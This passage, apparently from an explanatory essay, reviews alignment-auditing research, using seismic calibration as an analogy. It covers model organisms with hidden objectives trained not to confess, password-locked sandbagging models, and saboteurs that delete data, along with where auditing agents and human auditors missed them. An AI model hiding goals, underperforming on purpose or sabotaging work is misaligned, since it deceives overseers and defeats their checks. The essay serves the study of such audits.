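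An automated agent can start afresh as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that questions a model, searches its training data and examines its internal workings. In the same audit, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and it often stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

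Pooling can raise the success rate without making any single agent a better investigator. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success, four attempts have a 43% chance of including at least one success, but a person or program must still recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic warns that it used this model while developing the agent, so the figures may not hold for a new model. Seismologists take the same risk when they test travel-time corrections on the explosions they used to derive them.

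Another of Anthropic's agents designs and runs an evaluation for a behaviour that a researcher names. Anthropic applied these evaluations to models with and without the behaviour, and in 88% of runs the evaluation distinguished the two. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a calibration shot, because it checks whether an evaluation responds to the property it is supposed to measure. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so an evaluator who needs a test for a subtle behaviour should expect a success rate below 88%.

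A third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One hidden objective is too narrow a test, just as a single explosion calibrates only the seismic paths that start from it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 model organisms from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, planting each of 14 behaviours in four models that were trained differently. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

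They also trained the models not to confess. Without that training, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts, according to a summary of the work by Sheshadri and colleagues. Auditing such models would have tested little more than whether the auditor thought to ask about the behaviour. The stricter of two training methods reduced the confession rate to about 2%.

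The auditor was an agent based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each organism 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. It could guess up to ten behaviours at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that one of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Help given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
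|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, second AI model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, second AI model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
| Model completes an answer already begun, second AI model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, agent writes the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
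| Copy of the model adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods gave no benefit when the agent had to write the prompts itself, partly because it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text method, the agent never used it. The "more honest" copy did harm because it often produced confessions to faults that the model did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. A tool that produces good evidence on its own can therefore still make an automated audit worse.

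Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. An evaluator choosing between the two methods would want to know which behaviour was more likely, which nobody knows for a new model.

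The organisms' training mattered as much as the tools. The plain-text method succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on example conversations and given the stricter training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how many models of each kind Sheshadri and colleagues built.

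Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the results include no false-alarm rate. This matters more because the auditor gets ten guesses, so even a successful run may contain nine wrong answers. Suppose one new model in twenty has a hidden fault, and an auditor finds 58% of these faults but also flags 20% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 29 and wrongly flag 190. The 20% is invented, but without a measured false-alarm rate, the 58% is little help in judging how far to trust a flag.

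### Models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues did include benign models. Their audit concerned sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities during an evaluation. A team of three or four people prepared five models. Two underperformed unless their instructions contained a trigger that served as a password. One, Cedar, performed like a much smaller model on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on Intercode, the set of computer-security puzzles.

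The password addresses the difficulty of measuring capability directly. It contains no hint about how to solve the tasks, so if a model does better with it, the model must have had the ability all along. The rules required a gain of at least 10 percentage points on at least one set of tasks, and a statistical test on 100 questions had to show that the gain was unlikely to be chance. In its simplest form, this test, McNemar's, uses only the questions on which the password changed the result:

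χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions the model answered correctly only with the password, and c is the number it answered correctly only without it. The gain is significant at the usual level if χ² is above 3.84. A gain of 10 points is therefore significant if the password changed the result on no more than 26 of the 100 questions. If it changed more, the gain could be ordinary variation between runs.

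The other three models were benign, but two had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was a copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

A second team had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. The team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also retrain the models on a few correct examples. A sandbagging model counted as caught if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more, and a benign model counted as cleared if the team put it at 50% or less.

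| Model | What it was | Estimated probability of sandbagging, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with an odd habit | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with an odd habit | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

Without retraining, the auditors classified one model in five correctly. They flagged four models, of which only Oak was a true positive, so their precision was 25% and their recall 50%. They missed Cedar and wrote that it was the only model fit for release. With retraining, they classified two correctly, flagging Cedar and clearing Maple, but they missed Oak.

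The auditors wrongly thought it 95% likely that Yew, a disguised copy of Llama 3.1 8B, was hiding something, even though they had Llama 3.1 8B itself as a trusted model for comparison. From the scores alone, they could not tell a weak model that looks large from a strong model that is holding back.

Better access would probably have helped more if the team had had more time. They never retrained Yew or used the Intercode puzzles for retraining. Later analysis suggested that doing both would have cleared Yew and caught Oak. But Taylor and colleagues already knew the answers when they did this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the audit.

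Retraining on a single correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a higher score is not reliable proof of sandbagging. This matters much less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because a higher score raises the lower limit on the model's ability whether or not it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging before an evaluation. They give no general detection rates because they had only ten model organisms, counting a practice round, and one team of auditors.

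### Saboteurs that did not hide

Auditors did much better with models that did not try to hide their fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit procedure Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models.

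The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for both benign models. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the result depends on one auditor.

Working alone, the agent clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged and summarised thousands of scores. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An evaluator who checked only the agent's notes would have missed this failure, while the final report alone would have suggested that the agent couldn't detect two of the saboteurs.

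The choice of benign models also affected the result. Both behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases, so their scores were higher and the saboteurs stood out less. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have been obvious from the agent's scores. The calibration therefore depends as much on the benign models as on the faulty ones, just as a detector's performance depends on the noise at its station.

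### Is a planted fault like a natural one?

These success rates matter only if auditors who find planted faults would also find faults that arise in ordinary training, and there is good reason to doubt that they would. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations, the numbers they compute internally while processing text, before and after such training. In 33 model organisms, the differences revealed what the training had been about, even when the text was unrelated to it. They conclude that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of realistic training.

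Some model organisms are even easier to detect. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in models and found that the models often revealed them when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The researchers attribute this to peculiarities of the training documents and advise against describing an implanted fact as surprising. An auditor who found an implanted fact by asking this question would have detected a sign of the planting method, and might be no better at finding natural faults.

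In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method affects test results. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations, in small models. They adjusted the training so that, for each habit, nearly all the models showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference version. Even so, four tools for reading a model's internal workings did far better on some versions than on others.

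The planted habit was often harder to detect when researchers had mixed it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. It was generally much harder still to detect in models trained on another model organism's answers. Auditing tools that do well on ordinary model organisms may therefore do worse on real models.

The training that plants a fault can also make the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published model organisms with hidden decision rules and found that training had damaged them. Their score on ordinary conversation was 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means another language model can't tell it from the original's.

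Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler training method. One tool they tested, the logit lens, translates a model's activations into the words they most resemble. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the tool's success also rose with general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The 19 models share only three planted habits, so they are not independent cases, and a correlation can't prove that damage was the cause. But the correlation is enough to make the tool's success rate on a damaged model suspect.

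The errors thus run in both directions, so no single factor can correct for them, just as no single bias converts Nevada yields into Soviet ones. Errors in the sandbagging audit could also run either way. Taylor and colleagues note that their models may be harder to catch than models that sandbag naturally, because they don't reason openly about underperforming. Their models may also be easier to restore by retraining than a model that underperforms to pursue a goal of its own.

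Even if evaluators only want to compare tools, the AuditBench results suggest that the tool that does best on artificial models may not do best on real ones. Tools that read a model's activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those with stricter training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude more cautiously that auditors should test their tools on artificial models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

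Another reply is to use cases that nobody planted for the purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which suggests that they had the knowledge. Several methods produced more truthful answers, though none removed all the false ones, and the strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

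These models answer part of the objection, because their behaviour comes from commercial training rather than an experiment. But their developers still taught it deliberately, so the models may be a poor guide to faults that arise by accident. The ground truth is also less certain. Casademunt and colleagues drew more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model's answers, kept those that appeared in at least three of 20 answers, and had a different model check them, so an error common to both models would have survived. They also chose the 100 questions out of 960 on which a censored model had done worst, so the success rates apply to hard cases.

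### Grades of truth for AI models

The grades below are an analogy with the GT scale for seismic events and do not come from any of these studies.

| Grade | What supports it | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known by construction | Researchers trained the property in and confirmed that it is there | Cedar's better scores with its password | What else the training changed |
| Confirmed by independent methods | Methods with different weaknesses agree | A censored model's knowledge of a fact that it sometimes states correctly and that outside records confirm | Errors the methods share |
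| Inferred from one test suite | Scores on one set of tasks | The time horizon of an ordinary model | Faults in the tasks, harness or grader |

Training alone would not earn the top grade, because the model may not have learned what researchers meant to plant. They would have to measure how often the behaviour appears when it should and when it shouldn't, as Wang and colleagues recommend. If a model shows the behaviour in 40 of 50 suitable conversations, the rate is 80%, give or take 11 points. To show that the behaviour appears in fewer than 1% of other conversations, researchers would need about 300 of those conversations without a single case. Similarly, a detector would have to catch about 300 explosions without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

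A model could have different grades for different properties. "Benign" would usually deserve a lower grade than "faulty", because researchers know that a planted fault is present but don't know every other fault the model has. A mining company's list of blasts is incomplete in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor may have reported real quirks of the original Llama model, which the scoring would count as wrong guesses.

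For capabilities, the grade would have to work in one direction only. The true epicentre of a GT5 earthquake can lie on any side of the listed one, whereas a model's true ability is normally at or above its best score. A model's score with its password therefore sets a minimum for the evaluation's error but no maximum. If a model scores 40% on an evaluation and 75% with its password, the evaluation understates its ability by at least 35 points. If retraining later raises the score to 80%, the shortfall is at least 40 points.

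A second method makes the figure more reliable only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. The password and retraining both restored Cedar's performance, which is good evidence that the ability was there. But if both scores come from the same questions, a mistake in the answer key lowers both equally. Independent confirmation would need different tasks as well as a different way of drawing out the ability.

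Even the top grade would not show how closely a model resembles one with a natural fault, just as the precise positions of the Dead Sea shots don't make them suitable for calibrating yields in rock. A list of reference models would need to record separately how each model acquired its property, so that evaluators could check whether their tools work on properties acquired in different ways.
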